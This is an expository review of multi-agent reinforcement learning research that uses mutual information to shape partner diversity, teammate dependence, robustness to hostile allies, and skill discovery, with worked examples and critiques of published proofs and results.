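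Even without sabotage, rewarding low cross-play can favour the wrong population. Rahman and colleagues illustrate this with the corner game, where meeting at A or B gives a reward of 10 and meeting at C or D gives 8. Four members that cover all four corners have a LIPO score of $36-48\alpha$. A population with two A-players and two B-players gets $40-40\alpha$, which is higher for every positive $\alpha$. LIPO therefore ranks the duplicates higher and leaves out C and D, and they show that the closely related BRDiv does too. Their L-BRDiv avoids this because duplicates can't meet its margin requirement.

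Missing C and D lowers the score by at most 2 points in this game. An information term would give the four-corner population 2 bits and the duplicates 1 bit, but the duplicates could also reach 2 bits by taking different routes to the same corners.

### When are varied partners worth the cost?

In *Quantifying Agent Interaction in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cost-efficient Generalization*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024) use mutual information to predict when more diverse training partners will help. They define the Level of Influence as $I(R;\vartheta\mid\varphi)$, where $R$ is the agent's reward, $\vartheta$ is its partner's policy and $\varphi$ is the agent's own policy. Suppose an agent always plays A, and its partner is equally likely to be "always A" or "always B". If the two partners lead to different rewards, the influence is 1 bit. If the partners instead differ only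 in whether they tap the table, the influence is zero because tapping doesn't affect the reward.

Chen and colleagues measured influence in four two-player games, each on small, medium and large maps. They then measured how much training in populations of three or five, rather than by self-play, improved agents' reward with new partners. Within each game, they correlated influence with this improvement across the three maps. The four correlations average 0.85.

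That is suggestive, but each correlation is calculated from three points. The correlations are about 0.98 for Chicken, 0.92 for the Prisoner's Dilemma, 0.82 for Pure Coordination and 0.67 for Stag Hunt. Pooling all twelve maps gives about 0.77, although rewards in different games aren't strictly comparable. The test partners were all checkpoints from one self-play run, so they varied more in skill than in convention. The measure also ignores the size of an effect. A partner whose choice always changes the reward from 10 to 9.99 has as much influence, in bits, as one whose choice changes it from 10 to 0.

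Other experiments differ on whether more diversity helps. *PopGen* (2026) reports that more diverse populations raised the average reward with new partners in Overcooked, with little further gain beyond four members. *Adaptive Coordination in Social Embodied Rearrangement* (2023) rewarded partners for being distinguishable in a visually complex task, and reports 35% higher success than its baselines with new partners in unseen environments. In *Bidirectional Distillation*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained agents alongside imagined ones that alternated between imitating the agents' past policies and moving away from them. Their method ranked first in 22 of 25 test scenarios, including competitive ones, and did worse when they removed the phase of moving away from past policies. They rescaled the scores within each scenario, which hides how large the gains were.

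By contrast, *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind, and Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) found that the most behaviourally diverse Overcooked population in its comparison led to worse coordination with new partners. Several measures of diversity poorly predicted the final agent's performance. The agent benefited more from populations that helped it learn to infer what its partner was doing. These findings and the earlier ones are compatible if extra diversity helps only when it adds partners worth learning from. For example, a partner that moves randomly raises many diversity scores but teaches the agent little about working with a competent stranger.

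### Varying partners by blocking states

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing partner populations tend to contain either near-copies or unstructured noise. Its method, State-Blocked Coordination (SBC), creates variety by penalising partners for going near a chosen state, such as one square in a kitchen. The partners still earn the task reward, so they learn a sensible detour, which changes with the blocked state.

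One network controls all these partners and receives the blocked state as an input, much as a policy receives a latent code. No term rewards the partners for being distinguishable. The final agent doesn't receive the blocked state as an input, and it trains partly with these partners and partly with copies of itself. Because blocking an essential state, such as the one for picking up a plate, would make a partner useless, the algorithm gradually shifts towards blocking states whose avoidance reduces the return less.

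Kang and colleagues tested SBC in Overcooked and in a task where four agents have to spread out to four different destinations. These are the returns with partners from other seeds of the same method:

| Task | Self-play | MEP | Best earlier method | SBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four destinations | 77 | 128 | 236 | 957 |
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 83 | 107 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 41 | 143 | 175 | 316 |
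| Cramped Room | 187 | 205 | 227 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 10 | 43 | 140 | 160 |

The four-destination result is striking because the agents can be assigned to destinations in 24 ways, and every method scored above 940 in self-play. SBC also did best with partners trained by other methods.

In four of the five rows, the best earlier method was Fictitious Co-Play, which collects partners from different seeds and stages of training and has no diversity bonus. It beat MEP every time. Zhao and colleagues had found that MEP did better with their model of human play, even when Fictitious Co-Play had twice as many members. The rankings of these methods therefore seem to depend on the test partners and the implementation. Kang and colleagues also tuned SBC's settings for each environment but used published implementations of the other methods, so some of SBC's lead may come from tuning.

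SBC's ablations give stronger evidence that the blocked partners mattered. On Counter Circuit, removing them cut the cross-play return from 168 to 38. Removing the copies of the final agent cut it to 69, and choosing blocked states uniformly cut it to 119. Blocking one state at a time usually worked best. Too large a penalty lowered the return, as did too much weight on diversity in ScaPT. These results support training with varied partners, provided they are chosen carefully.

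Forty people then played one-minute Overcooked games with agents from each method, without knowing which was which. SBC agents scored highest on all five layouts. They also had the fewest collisions per delivery, and participants rated them the smoothest to work with. Scores with people were generally lower than scores between agents, which Kang and colleagues attribute to differences in the participants' experience with the game.

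## Should an agent's actions depend more or less on whom it faces?

Even an agent trained with varied partners has to decide how much to react to a new one. Some methods strengthen the link between partner and action by giving agents more information about their team or rewarding behaviour that depends on it, because the right action often depends on who else is there. Other methods penalise $I(c;a\mid o)$, the dependence of an agent's actions $a$ on what it knows of its counterparts $c$, given everything else it observes $o$. The rationale is that much of this dependence reflects habits of the training team and will mislead the agent elsewhere.

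### When the right action depends on the team

*Coach-Player Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Team Composition* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a task in which agents do worse if they ignore each other. The team's reward is the highest skill among the agents who work, plus 1, minus the number of agents who work. Suppose an agent of skill 2 has a teammate whose skill is equally likely to be 3 or 1. If the agent rests beside the stronger teammate and works beside the weaker one, the team can average 2.5. If it does the same thing in both cases, the team can average at most 2. Adapting therefore gains 0.5 but requires 1 bit of mutual information between the agent's action and its teammate's skill, so a penalty above 0.5 per bit would make it score worse than ignoring the teammate.

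Their method, COPA, adds a coach that sees the whole environment, while each player sees only its surroundings. Every four steps, the coach sends each player a vector $z$, a continuous latent code that the player acts on until the next message. With $s$ for the state and $\zeta$ for what the player observes and does before the next message, COPA maximises a classifier bound:

$$I(z;\zeta\mid s)\;\ge\;H(z\mid s)+\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(z\mid \zeta,s)\big]$$

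This term trains a player to follow its code, whether or not the code suits the team. Random codes would score just as well on it if the players followed them. Only the return gives the coach an incentive to send different codes to different teams.

In the main test, players with different speeds and skills collected three kinds of resource and chased off an invader. They trained in teams of two to four. These are the average rewards in new teams, including teams that gained and lost members during play:

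| Method | 5 players | 6 players | 2–6, changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written greedy rule | 115 | 142 | 72 |
| No coach, local views | 97 | 115 | 66 |
| No coach, full views | 157 | 180 | 114 |
| COPA, coach sends at 25% of steps | 176 | 203 | 125 |
| COPA, coach sends at 13% of steps | 169 | 195 | 120 |

The coach clearly helped. How much the information term contributed is less certain, because Liu and colleagues removed the term only in a comparison of training curves. In that comparison, COPA without the term did about as well as players with full views, and COPA with it did better.

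One result from Liu and colleagues supports making an agent's actions depend less on its teammates. In a firefighting game, players without a coach did worse in new teams when they saw the whole map than when they saw part of it. The researchers suspect that the full view made learning harder. Information about the team seems to have helped more when a coach condensed it than when every player received all of it.

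Konan, Seraj and Gombolay (2022), in *Iterated Reasoning with Mutual Information in Cooperative and Byzantine Decentralized Teaming*, let agents communicate instead. In their method, InfoPG, each agent makes a provisional choice, exchanges it with its neighbours, and revises its choice in light of theirs, up to three times, before it acts. In Pistonball, where a row of pistons moves a ball, InfoPG agents scored 7.47, compared with 1.06 for agents that communicated without this kind of reasoning and 0.89 for agents that didn't communicate. The agents were tested with the teammates they had trained with, so the result shows the value of responding to familiar agents.

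InfoPG has no explicit information term. Konan and colleagues argue that training for reward raises mutual information anyway, because it raises a lower bound, $\pi\log\pi$, where $\pi$ is the probability of an agent's likeliest action given its neighbour's. But mutual information is never negative and this bound is never positive, so the bound can't show how much information there is. It reaches its maximum, zero, for an agent that always plays the same action whatever its neighbour does, although their derivation excludes this agent by assuming that all actions are equally common overall. The scores are better evidence for InfoPG than the theorem is.

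### What a helper can learn from a partner's actions

A firmer theoretical result comes from Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*. A person repeatedly chooses among $N$ slot-machine arms without knowing which pays best. A robot sees each choice and decides which arm to pull, but only the person sees the reward. If the robot is to pull a wrong arm with probability at most $f$, the person's choices $h$ must carry enough information about the best arm $j^*$:

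$$I(j^*;h)\;\ge\;(1-f)\log_2 N-1$$

Choosing the right one of four arms with a 10% error rate requires at least 0.8 bits of information about the person. This bound comes from a simplified form of Fano's inequality, a standard limit on guessing from incomplete evidence. The full inequality gives a higher minimum of 1.37 bits. A robot that ignored the person would be right one time in four, however well it had trained.

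The condition is necessary but not sufficient. Chan and colleagues simulated twelve kinds of human player and found that the more information a player's first five choices carried, the lower the assisted team's regret tended to be (correlation −0.82). Regret is the reward the team lost by not always pulling the best arm. One of the easiest players to help kept the same arm after a win and switched after a loss. This player never settles on the best arm when alone, but each choice shows whether the last pull won. With a robot trained to help, the team's regret was 3.5, close to the best unassisted player's 3.2.

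The robot can use the information in the player's choices only if it interprets them correctly. With the right model of the player, the robot's help raised the reward by 3.75. When the robot assumed that the same player already knew the best arm and made occasional mistakes, its help lowered the reward by 1.97. This mistaken assumption made help worse than no help for four of the five kinds of learner in that comparison.

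### Inferring a partner's convention

Unfamiliar partners pose the same problem of interpretation. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* illustrates it with a game in which Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four signals. Bob can guess the number, gaining a point if right and losing one if wrong, or pass for zero. Either way, he then learns the number. Alice uses one of 24 possible pairings of numbers with signals. If Bob never learns which, he loses half a point per guess on average, so he should always pass. If he passes on the first three new signals, remembers what they meant and infers the fourth by elimination, he scores about 13 points over the game's 16 rounds.

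To prepare for such partners, the method trains one specialist policy for each group of similar training partners. It measures the similarity of two pairs by having them swap partners, then dividing their total score after the swap by their total score before it. In the flourish game, a partner who plays A with a tap and one who plays A without it have a similarity of 1, so they would share a group because the tap doesn't affect the score. A partner who plays A and one who plays B have a similarity of 0. During play, the agent chooses a specialist using a network that estimates the partner's intentions, such as fetching an onion in Overcooked.

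The intention network learns with cross-entropy, the standard loss for a classifier, rather than a mutual-information objective. The agent's actions depend on the partner because the specialists get more reward that way. The training partners in the signalling game came from MEP, so an entropy bonus did help make them varied. In that game, the method did about as well as a single best-response agent when there were few training partners, and outperformed it as the number grew. The single agent tended to learn one policy that worked passably with every partner. The method's advantage in Overcooked also grew with the number of training partners.

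### Putting a price on team information

Wang, Ye and Lu (2023), in *Mutual-Information Regularized Multi-Agent Policy Iteration*, take the opposite approach. They reason that team composition may change in ways that training never covered, so an agent that relies heavily on it is fragile. Their method, MIPI, splits what an agent observes into its own information $o$ and team information $c$, which covers other agents and anything else that varies with the team. It then subtracts a penalty from the shared reward $r$:

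$$r-\alpha\sum_i\log\frac{\pi^i(a^i\mid o^i,c^i)}{\bar\pi^i(a^i\mid o^i)}$$

Here $\bar\pi^i$ is the agent's average policy over the teams it might be in. The log-ratio is zero when the agent acts as it would on average, and its expected value is $I(c;a\mid o)$. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much each nat counts in the objective.

The average policy depends on the policy being trained, so MIPI updates them in turn:

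$$\bar\pi(a\mid o)=\sum_c \hat p(c\mid o)\,\pi(a\mid o,c),\qquad \pi(a\mid o,c)\propto\bar\pi(a\mid o)\,e^{Q(o,c,a)/\alpha}$$

$Q$ is the estimated return from an action. The probabilities $\hat p$ come from imaginary teams that the algorithm makes by randomly splitting the current team. If $Q$ is fixed, the alternation is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm from information theory, and it converges.

Suppose action A is right in 80% of teams and B in the other 20%, and a right action earns 1. Starting from a coin toss, the updates converge to these policies:

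| $\alpha$ | Chance of A in the common teams | Chance of A in the rare teams | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

When the penalty on information is small, the agent can respond to its team, but when it is large, the agent does what is usually right, even though this works less well in rare teams. The middle row is a compromise between the two. A fixed weight can produce such a compromise when it penalises information, but often can't when it rewards information.

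### From five agents to eight

Wang and colleagues trained teams of three to five StarCraft units against equal numbers of enemies, then tested them in battles with six, seven and eight on each side. They used three sets of maps, SZ, CSZ and MMM, with different mixes of unit types. The table gives win rates in training and with eight agents. REFIL is the rival method that did best in training, and the two middle columns are versions of MIPI, one without the penalty and one without any team information:

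| Maps and team size | MIPI | No penalty | No team information | REFIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SZ, 3–5 | 0.659 | 0.621 | 0.546 | 0.674 |
| SZ, 8 | 0.276 | 0.154 | 0.221 | 0.236 |
| CSZ, 3–5 | 0.548 | 0.542 | 0.506 | 0.568 |
| CSZ, 8 | 0.261 | 0.172 | 0.270 | 0.164 |
| MMM, 3–5 | 0.548 | 0.545 | 0.396 | 0.605 |
| MMM, 8 | 0.467 | 0.319 | 0.315 | 0.224 |

On the MMM maps, MIPI had a lower win rate than REFIL in training (0.548 against 0.605), but won about twice as often with eight agents (0.467 against 0.224), as would be expected if REFIL had come to rely on details of small teams. However, Wang and colleagues later found that REFIL generalised better on MMM after they installed a newer graphics driver, with no change to the code. They report that MIPI could still beat REFIL with new penalty weights, but because the gap depends on the driver, it is poor evidence of how large MIPI's benefit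 is.

The version without the penalty is a fairer comparison because it shares MIPI's architecture. MIPI beat it in eight of the nine tests with larger teams. With eight agents on MMM, MIPI scored 0.467 (standard deviation 0.07) and the version without the penalty scored 0.319 (0.11), over five runs. This is evidence that the penalty itself helps, though the gain on MMM was closer to 50% than to 100%.

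Removing team information altogether also worked surprisingly well on SZ and CSZ, where it beat the version without a penalty in five of the six larger-team tests and tied in the other. On CSZ with seven and eight agents, it scored slightly higher than MIPI. Agents trained in small teams had apparently learned to use team information in ways that hurt them in larger ones. On MMM, where the units have more specialised roles, removing this information cut the training score from 0.545 to 0.396 and gave no benefit in larger teams.

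A very high penalty did worse than removing the information. At $\alpha=0.5$ on MMM, the win rate was 0.277 in training and 0.139 with eight agents. A possible reason is that $e^{Q/\alpha}$ in the update formula is close to 1 for every action when $\alpha$ is large, so each update barely moves the policy towards better actions, and the StarCraft experiments used only four updates at a time.

Wang and colleagues also tried MIPI on the resource-collection task from the COPA experiments, where it beat four methods that have no coach. They didn't compare it with COPA, so methods from both sides have succeeded at this task but haven't been compared directly.

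### A matrix game with a better answer

To explain why the penalty helps, Wang and colleagues use a one-round game. Each of two agents has type A or B and plays 0 or 1. They train as A with B and as B with A, then face a test in which both are type B:

| Types of agents 1 and 2 | Play 0, 0 | Play 0, 1 | Play 1, 0 | Play 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B (training) | 8 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A (training) | 8 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
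| B, B (test) | 8 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

They present "both play 0" as the choice that generalises, because it earns 8 with every team, and report that the information penalty reduced overfitting to the training teams. But the rule "type A plays 0, type B plays 1" earns 10 with all three teams. An agent can follow this rule by looking only at its own type, so its actions don't depend on its teammate and it incurs no penalty.

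The conclusion to draw from the example therefore depends on what the agents can see. Wang and colleagues don't specify this, although their general set-up assumes that every agent sees the full state. If the agents see neither type, the best they can do is both play 0. But that pair of actions averages 8 in training, and every other fixed pair averages at most 5, so ordinary training for reward would find it without a penalty.

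If agents see both types, they can't learn from the training teams which one matters, because an agent of type A always has a teammate of type B and vice versa. An agent could learn the right rule, which uses its own type, or a rule that uses its teammate's type ("play 0 if the teammate is B") and is equivalent in training. In the test, two agents that use their own types earn 10, and two that use their teammates' types earn 8. If one uses its own type and the other its teammate's, they earn nothing. This illustrates overfitting well, but the exact penalty can't prevent it. An agent's own type determines its teammate's in training, so $I(c;a\mid o)$ is zero for every policy. The penalty could matter only if it were computed with imaginary teams that broke this link, and it would then favour the rule that earns 10.

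Even if the designer counted both types as team information, the penalty would be too small to bring the rule's total below 8. Each agent following the rule would be penalised for 0.69 nats, so at this game's weight of 0.5 the total would be $10-0.5\times2\times0.69\approx9.31$.

The game also violates the assumption in MIPI's convergence proof that the team's expected return is a weighted sum of separate scores for each agent's action. In the first row of the table, switching agent 2 from 0 to 1 adds 2 if agent 1 plays 0 and nothing if agent 1 plays 1, so no such sum can reproduce these returns. The proof also holds the average policy fixed, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that updating it breaks the convergence guarantee for the whole algorithm.

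### Caution about the whole history

Teammates can also malfunction or turn hostile. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains agents in normal conditions and subtracts $\lambda I(h;a)$ from the reward, where $h$ is everything the agents have seen and done so far. Its method, MIR3, is broader than MIPI because it penalises responses to anything in the history, including useful facts about the task. Li, Xu and colleagues compare it to a driver who keeps a safe distance without imagining every possible accident.

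They offer a proof that this makes agents robust to allies who act in the worst possible way. Let $J$ be the normal return plus the average worst-case return when some allies turn hostile, with an entropy bonus in each part. Their result is

$$J(\pi)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \big(r_t-\lambda I(h_t;a_t)\big)\Big]$$

where the average on the right is over normal play. The derivation drops the reward earned under attack, which is valid only if that reward can't be negative. With non-negative rewards and a finite set of actions, though, the inequality is true for a trivial reason. The normal return alone is already at least as large as the right-hand side, whatever happens under attack. In the A/B game, a pair that always plays A earns 1 in normal play and has no dependence on history, so the right-hand side is 1. If one of them turns hostile and plays B, they earn 0. The inequality still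 holds, since $1+0\ge1$, so it gives no guarantee of robustness.

The proof also assumes that attacks make all histories equally likely. Li and colleagues concede that this may not be true in practice and was not true in their own tests, which used one or two hostile agents. An earlier version, also titled *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023), adds that the bound can be loose and that training directly against an attacker may work better when there are only a few possible threats.

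The experiments are more persuasive. Li and colleagues froze each trained team, then trained an attacker to control one member and do as much damage as possible. Across six StarCraft tasks, MIR3 performed better under attack than methods that train against attackers, and equally well without an attacker. The teams had extra units because the original battles were unwinnable with one member under an attacker's control. MIR3 also did best with two attackers and in simulated drone swarms. On ten small wheeled robots trying to gather in one place, its average reward was 14.29% above the best alternative's, over ten runs per method.

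According to the earlier version, agents trained without the penalty in the simulated gathering task learned to huddle and wait for stragglers, which works when every straggler is trying to join. When a hostile agent stayed away, they waited forever. MIR3's agents chased it, although they had never met a hostile agent in training. The real robots didn't chase, but they gathered without being led astray.

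As with MIPI, the weight has to be small. In the StarCraft task where Li and colleagues varied it, values up to 0.0005 improved robustness and slightly improved normal play. At higher values, both collapsed because agents could no longer respond to the battle.

### Raising one term and lowering the other

The two sides conflict less than they seem to, because an agent's own code and its information about the team are different variables. Suppose an agent in a repeated A/B game has a random code $z$ with two values, and its partner's last letter $c$ was equally likely to be A or B:

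| How the agent chooses | $I(z;a)$ | $I(c;a)$ | $I(c;a\mid z)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each code has its own letter | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| It copies the partner's last letter | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One code copies, the other does the opposite | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent in the first row would satisfy both a designer who rewards distinct codes and one who penalises dependence on the partner. The agent in the last row reacts to its partner in every round, but a penalty on $I(c;a)$ would not detect this because the two codes cancel out. A designer who combines the two terms therefore needs a penalty that holds the code fixed, as $I(c;a\mid o,z)$ does.

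For a single action, the terms also share a limited budget:

$$I(z;a\mid o)+I(c;a\mid o,z)\;\le\;\log_2|A|$$

where $o$ leaves out the partner and $|A|$ is the number of actions. With two actions, a full bit of code information leaves no room for the partner to influence the action once the code is set. The partner can still influence which code the agent uses. An agent could keep several policies that each ignore a partner's incidental habits, and use evidence about the partner only to choose among them. With four policies, each choice would depend on the partner by at most 2 bits.

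COPA fits this pattern, since its information term concerns the code, but MRA's $I(m;g\mid o)$ conflicts with MIPI. The game $m$ is defined by the number of agents in each role, which MIPI treats as team information. Suppose an agent's own observation doesn't reveal the team's size, its representation $g$ records that size, and it plays A in small teams and B in large ones. If both sizes are equally common, MRA's objective would reward 1 bit for recording the size and 1 bit for acting on it. MIPI would penalise the 1 bit of dependence on the team.

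Which objective is better depends on whether the rule learned from the training teams still works in new ones. Zhang and colleagues expected good play to change with the population in a way that agents could learn, and MRA did well in their tests. Wang and colleagues expected agents trained on a few small teams to learn a rule that would fail in others, and their results without team information suggest that this happened on two of the three sets of maps. The experiments used different tasks and rivals, so they don't show which expectation is more often right.

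### Cues that stop working

The same choice arises with any cue about a partner. Suppose 70% of partners in a one-round A/B game play A, and a badge predicts the partner's letter with 95% accuracy in training. An agent that follows the badge expects to earn 0.95, and one that ignores it and plays A expects 0.70. If the badge is only 60% accurate with new partners, following it earns 0.60, so ignoring it is better, as it is whenever the badge's accuracy is below 70%.

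Choosing the penalty weight requires a guess about how accurate the badge will be later, which can't be learned from the training data. In this example, copying the badge creates about 0.90 bits of dependence and gains 0.25 in training. If the penalty weight is above about 0.28 per bit, ignoring the badge scores higher than copying it outright. A weight that high would be a good choice if the badge were about to become useless, but a bad one if it stayed accurate.

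Mutual information also can't distinguish a helpful cue from a reliably misleading one. If partners are equally likely to play A or B, a badge that is right 90% of the time and one that is wrong 90% of the time both carry 0.53 bits about what the partner will play. An agent that has learned to trust badges would earn 0.9 with the first and 0.1 with the second. Chan and colleagues' robots failed similarly when they misread informative choices.

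If a cue is already unreliable in training, agents can learn to discount it from reward alone. Konan and colleagues made one piston act at random throughout training. The standard version of InfoPG, which only reinforces responses to neighbours, did much worse than it had without the random piston. A version that also discouraged responses with below-average results performed best. Learning this way is useful when a teammate is visibly faulty, but it can't prepare an agent for a teammate that becomes faulty later.

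An opponent can deliberately change a cue that the agent relies on. In the game where one player scores on a match and the other on a mismatch, an agent that tries to match by copying its opponent's last letter will score 0 against an opponent who switches every round. Tossing a coin guarantees an average of 0.5. An agent that always plays A doesn't depend on its opponent at all but can also score 0, so lowering dependence isn't enough for safety. The agent must also be unpredictable, which an information penalty doesn't require.

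A compromise is to copy the opponent's last letter in 20% of rounds and toss a coin in the rest. The agent then scores between 0.4 and 0.6 on average, depending on whether the opponent repeats its letters or switches them. If both letters are equally common, the agent's actions share only 0.03 bits with the opponent's last letter, so even a very small amount of shared information can noticeably raise or lower the score.

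A low average dependence can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose an agent always plays A unless it sees a signal that occurs in 1% of training rounds, when it plays B. Its dependence on the signal is only 0.08 bits, but an opponent who discovers the signal can control which action the agent plays. Assuming that all histories are equally likely, as MIR3's proof does, wouldn't remove the problem. With 100 equally likely histories, a special response to one of them still adds only 0.08 bits. Training an attacker against the finished agents, as Li and colleagues did, looks for such a signal more directly, though it can miss one that the attacker never tries.

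## Why can more information bring no higher return?

A small dependence can greatly reduce an agent's return, while a policy set can carry many bits of information about its codes and earn no more than a single policy. Mutual information depends on how reliably an observer could tell behaviours apart, but not on how far apart they are or how much return they earn.

Suppose a robot stops one centimetre left of its starting point under one code and one centimetre right under another. If the observer can measure the position accurately, the code and the position share 1 bit. They still share 1 bit if the robot stops ten metres to either side. Ozair and colleagues point out that KL divergence stays the same under any invertible transformation of the data, so stretching, shuffling or renaming the positions doesn't change the mutual information.

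According to *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023), this property explains why robots in skill discovery often learn simple, static behaviours when trained only to maximise mutual information. *Wasserstein Distance Maximizing Intrinsic Control* (2021) had raised the same concern about skills that are easy to tell apart but stay close to the starting state.

### Every policy is a point

Eysenbach and colleagues' 2021 work on the geometry of skills describes a policy by the share of discounted time it spends in each state. With three states, these shares are three numbers that add up to 1, so each policy can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Any mixture of two achievable points is also achievable, so the achievable points form a solid shape with flat sides and corners, called a polytope.

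If the reward depends only on the state, a policy's average reward is $\sum_s \rho(s)\,r(s)$, where $\rho(s)$ is the share of time it spends in state $s$. This is linear in $\rho$, so some corner of the set of achievable $\rho$ always gives the maximum. Conversely, every corner is optimal for some reward.

The information between skills and states is the average KL divergence from each skill's point to the skills' average point. Maximising it gives probability only to the skills farthest from that average, which are all equally far from it. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that these skills lie at corners, so each is optimal for some reward. But other corners may be closer to the average, and the objective leaves those out.

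The following example, made up for illustration, has three actions. Each sends the agent to one of three rooms, where it stays:

| Action | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Go right | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Wander | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Using "go left" and "go right" equally often gives the maximum information, 0.45 bits. "Wander" is also a corner, but it is only 0.06 bits from the average of the other two, and using all three equally often would lower the information to 0.31 bits. An agent that maximises information therefore never wanders. If only room 3 has a reward, the agent reaches it 10% of the time, instead of 20% by wandering. Extra codes wouldn't help, because they would only duplicate "go left" and "go right".

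Eysenbach and colleagues also bound the number of distinct skills. With $|S|$ states, the unknowns are the $|S|-1$ numbers that determine the average point and the skills' common distance from it. Each skill must lie at exactly that distance, which adds one equation. After $|S|$ skills, the equations determine all the unknowns, so another corner could lie at the same distance only by coincidence. Without such a coincidence, there are at most $|S|$ distinct skills. The polytope can have up to $|A|^{|S|}$ corners, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. With ten states and five actions, that means at most 10 skills for up to 9.8 million corners. Including actions in the information term doesn't fix this.

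Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Task Adaptation from Skills*, allow for coincidences and find a different problem, which is that maximum information doesn't guarantee well-separated skills. When several corners are equally far from the average, different sets of skills can tie for maximum information, and one of these sets may contain two skills that are nearly the same.

Eysenbach and colleagues also use the geometry to prove a positive result: the skills' average state distribution is the best worst-case starting point for learning an unknown task. They judge a starting point by the remaining regret plus the KL divergence from that point. They acknowledge that the result assumes an idealised learner that can move directly from one state distribution to another. Yang and colleagues object that most practical methods start from one of the learned skills, not from their average.

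### A guaranteed return from information

In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) ask when information does guarantee a better return. They define a state's potential empowerment as the most information that any set of skills starting there could carry about a future state. They prove that it equals the radius of the polytope of achievable distributions, which is the KL divergence between the farthest distribution and a centre chosen to make that divergence as small as possible. In one grid world, an agent that sought high empowerment picked up a key before going to the middle of the room, because the key gave it access to more squares.

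Their main result about return concerns an agent that has a set of skills and then learns what each state is worth. Rewards are independent from state to state and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and, in the simplest case, a variance equal to the number of states. The agent picks the skill with the highest expected reward. If $J$ is the average reward it then gets, and $I$ is the information between skills and future states in nats, then

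$$J\;\ge\;\frac{I}{c\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx 0.5\,I,\qquad c\approx0.8$$

A skill chosen before the rewards were known would earn zero on average, so $J$ is the gain from choosing a skill once they are known. The variance grows with the number of states so that splitting one state into two identical copies doesn't change the distribution of returns.

The proof has two steps. First, choosing the best skill is at least as good as choosing the better of one particular skill and the average of all of them. Both options have an expected reward of zero, so the expected reward of the better one is half the average gap between their rewards. This gap grows with the distance between their state distributions. Second, the mutual information can be large only if the skills' state distributions are far from their average.

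The reverse doesn't hold, so the bound can be loose. Ji and colleagues tested it in small worlds where each skill aims for its own destination. These values follow from their formulas, leaving out time spent at the start:

| Destinations | Chance of reaching the intended one | Information (nats) | Guaranteed $J$ | Actual $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.5% | 0.014 | 0.007 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 100% | 1.39 | 0.69 | 2.06 |
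| 100 | 100% | 4.61 | 2.28 | 25.1 |

With four destinations, the bound guarantees about 3% of the actual value when control is weak and 33% when it is complete. The bound is looser under weak control because halving a small difference between skills halves $J$ but cuts the information to about a quarter. With a hundred destinations, the bound guarantees only 9%. Information grows with the logarithm of the number of destinations, whereas $J$ grows faster than the square root of that number, mainly because the variance of the rewards also increases.

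### Fewer bits and a better choice

A lower bound doesn't determine which of two skill sets is better. Ji and colleagues compare a set of two skills, which always reach their own destinations, with a set of three, which reach theirs 77% of the time and otherwise end up at either of the other two destinations with equal probability. The two-skill set has higher mutual information, but the three-skill set offers an extra chance of finding a high reward and adapts better in this comparison.

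That comparison uses a reward variance of 2 for the pair and 3 for the trio, to match the number of destinations. If an agent is choosing between two starting points in the same world, the variance should be the same for both. The result then reverses, though a slightly more reliable trio restores it:

| Skill set | Information (nats) | $J$, variance 2 or 3 | $J$, variance 1 for all |
|---|---|---|---|
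| Two skills, 100% reliable | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Three skills, 77% reliable | 0.39 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Three skills, 80% reliable | 0.46 | 1.03 | 0.59 |

The general point therefore survives: a less informative set can be more useful even when the rewards are equally variable.

The gap can be much larger when nearby states have similar rewards. Suppose a robot has a million skills, each of which moves it in one step to a different spot and keeps it there, and all the spots lie within a millimetre of one point. With a discount factor of 0.95, the skills carry $0.95\log_2 10^6\approx18.9$ bits about the future state. But if the reward changes by at most 1 per metre, the average rewards of any two skills differ by at most 0.0019. Ji and colleagues prove that with a continuum of spots, the information can be infinite while this difference stays within the same limit. This doesn't contradict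 their theorem, which allows neighbouring states to have unrelated rewards.

In their last counterexample, the reward varies only with something the agent doesn't control. Suppose 1,024 skills each lead to a different state, again with a discount factor of 0.95, so that they carry 9.5 bits. Every skill spends the same 5% of discounted time in the starting state. If only that state's reward varies and all the destinations give the same reward, every skill earns the same amount and $J$ is zero. More generally, when rewards vary more along some directions in the space of states than others, the guarantee shrinks with the smallest standard deviation in any direction, and disappears if that is zero. The set with A0 and A1 in the flourish game fails this way, since its policies differ only in the flourish.

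### What carries over to a new counterpart?

Neither Eysenbach and colleagues nor Ji and colleagues study games with unfamiliar partners or opponents, so applying their results to such games is an inference. The inference is easiest in a one-round game, such as the A/B game with the agent's own letter as the outcome. Changing the partner changes only the reward, so the polytope stays the same and the best reply to any partner is still at a corner. With only two letters, maximising information covers both corners.

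In a longer game, a new partner can also change the dynamics. Suppose a training partner always holds a door open, so one code takes the agent into room 1 and the other takes it into room 2. The codes and rooms share 1 bit of information. If a new partner keeps the door shut, both codes leave the agent in room 1. The shared information falls to zero, although the agent's policies and the value of each room are unchanged. The theorems about return assume fixed dynamics, so they don't cover this loss.

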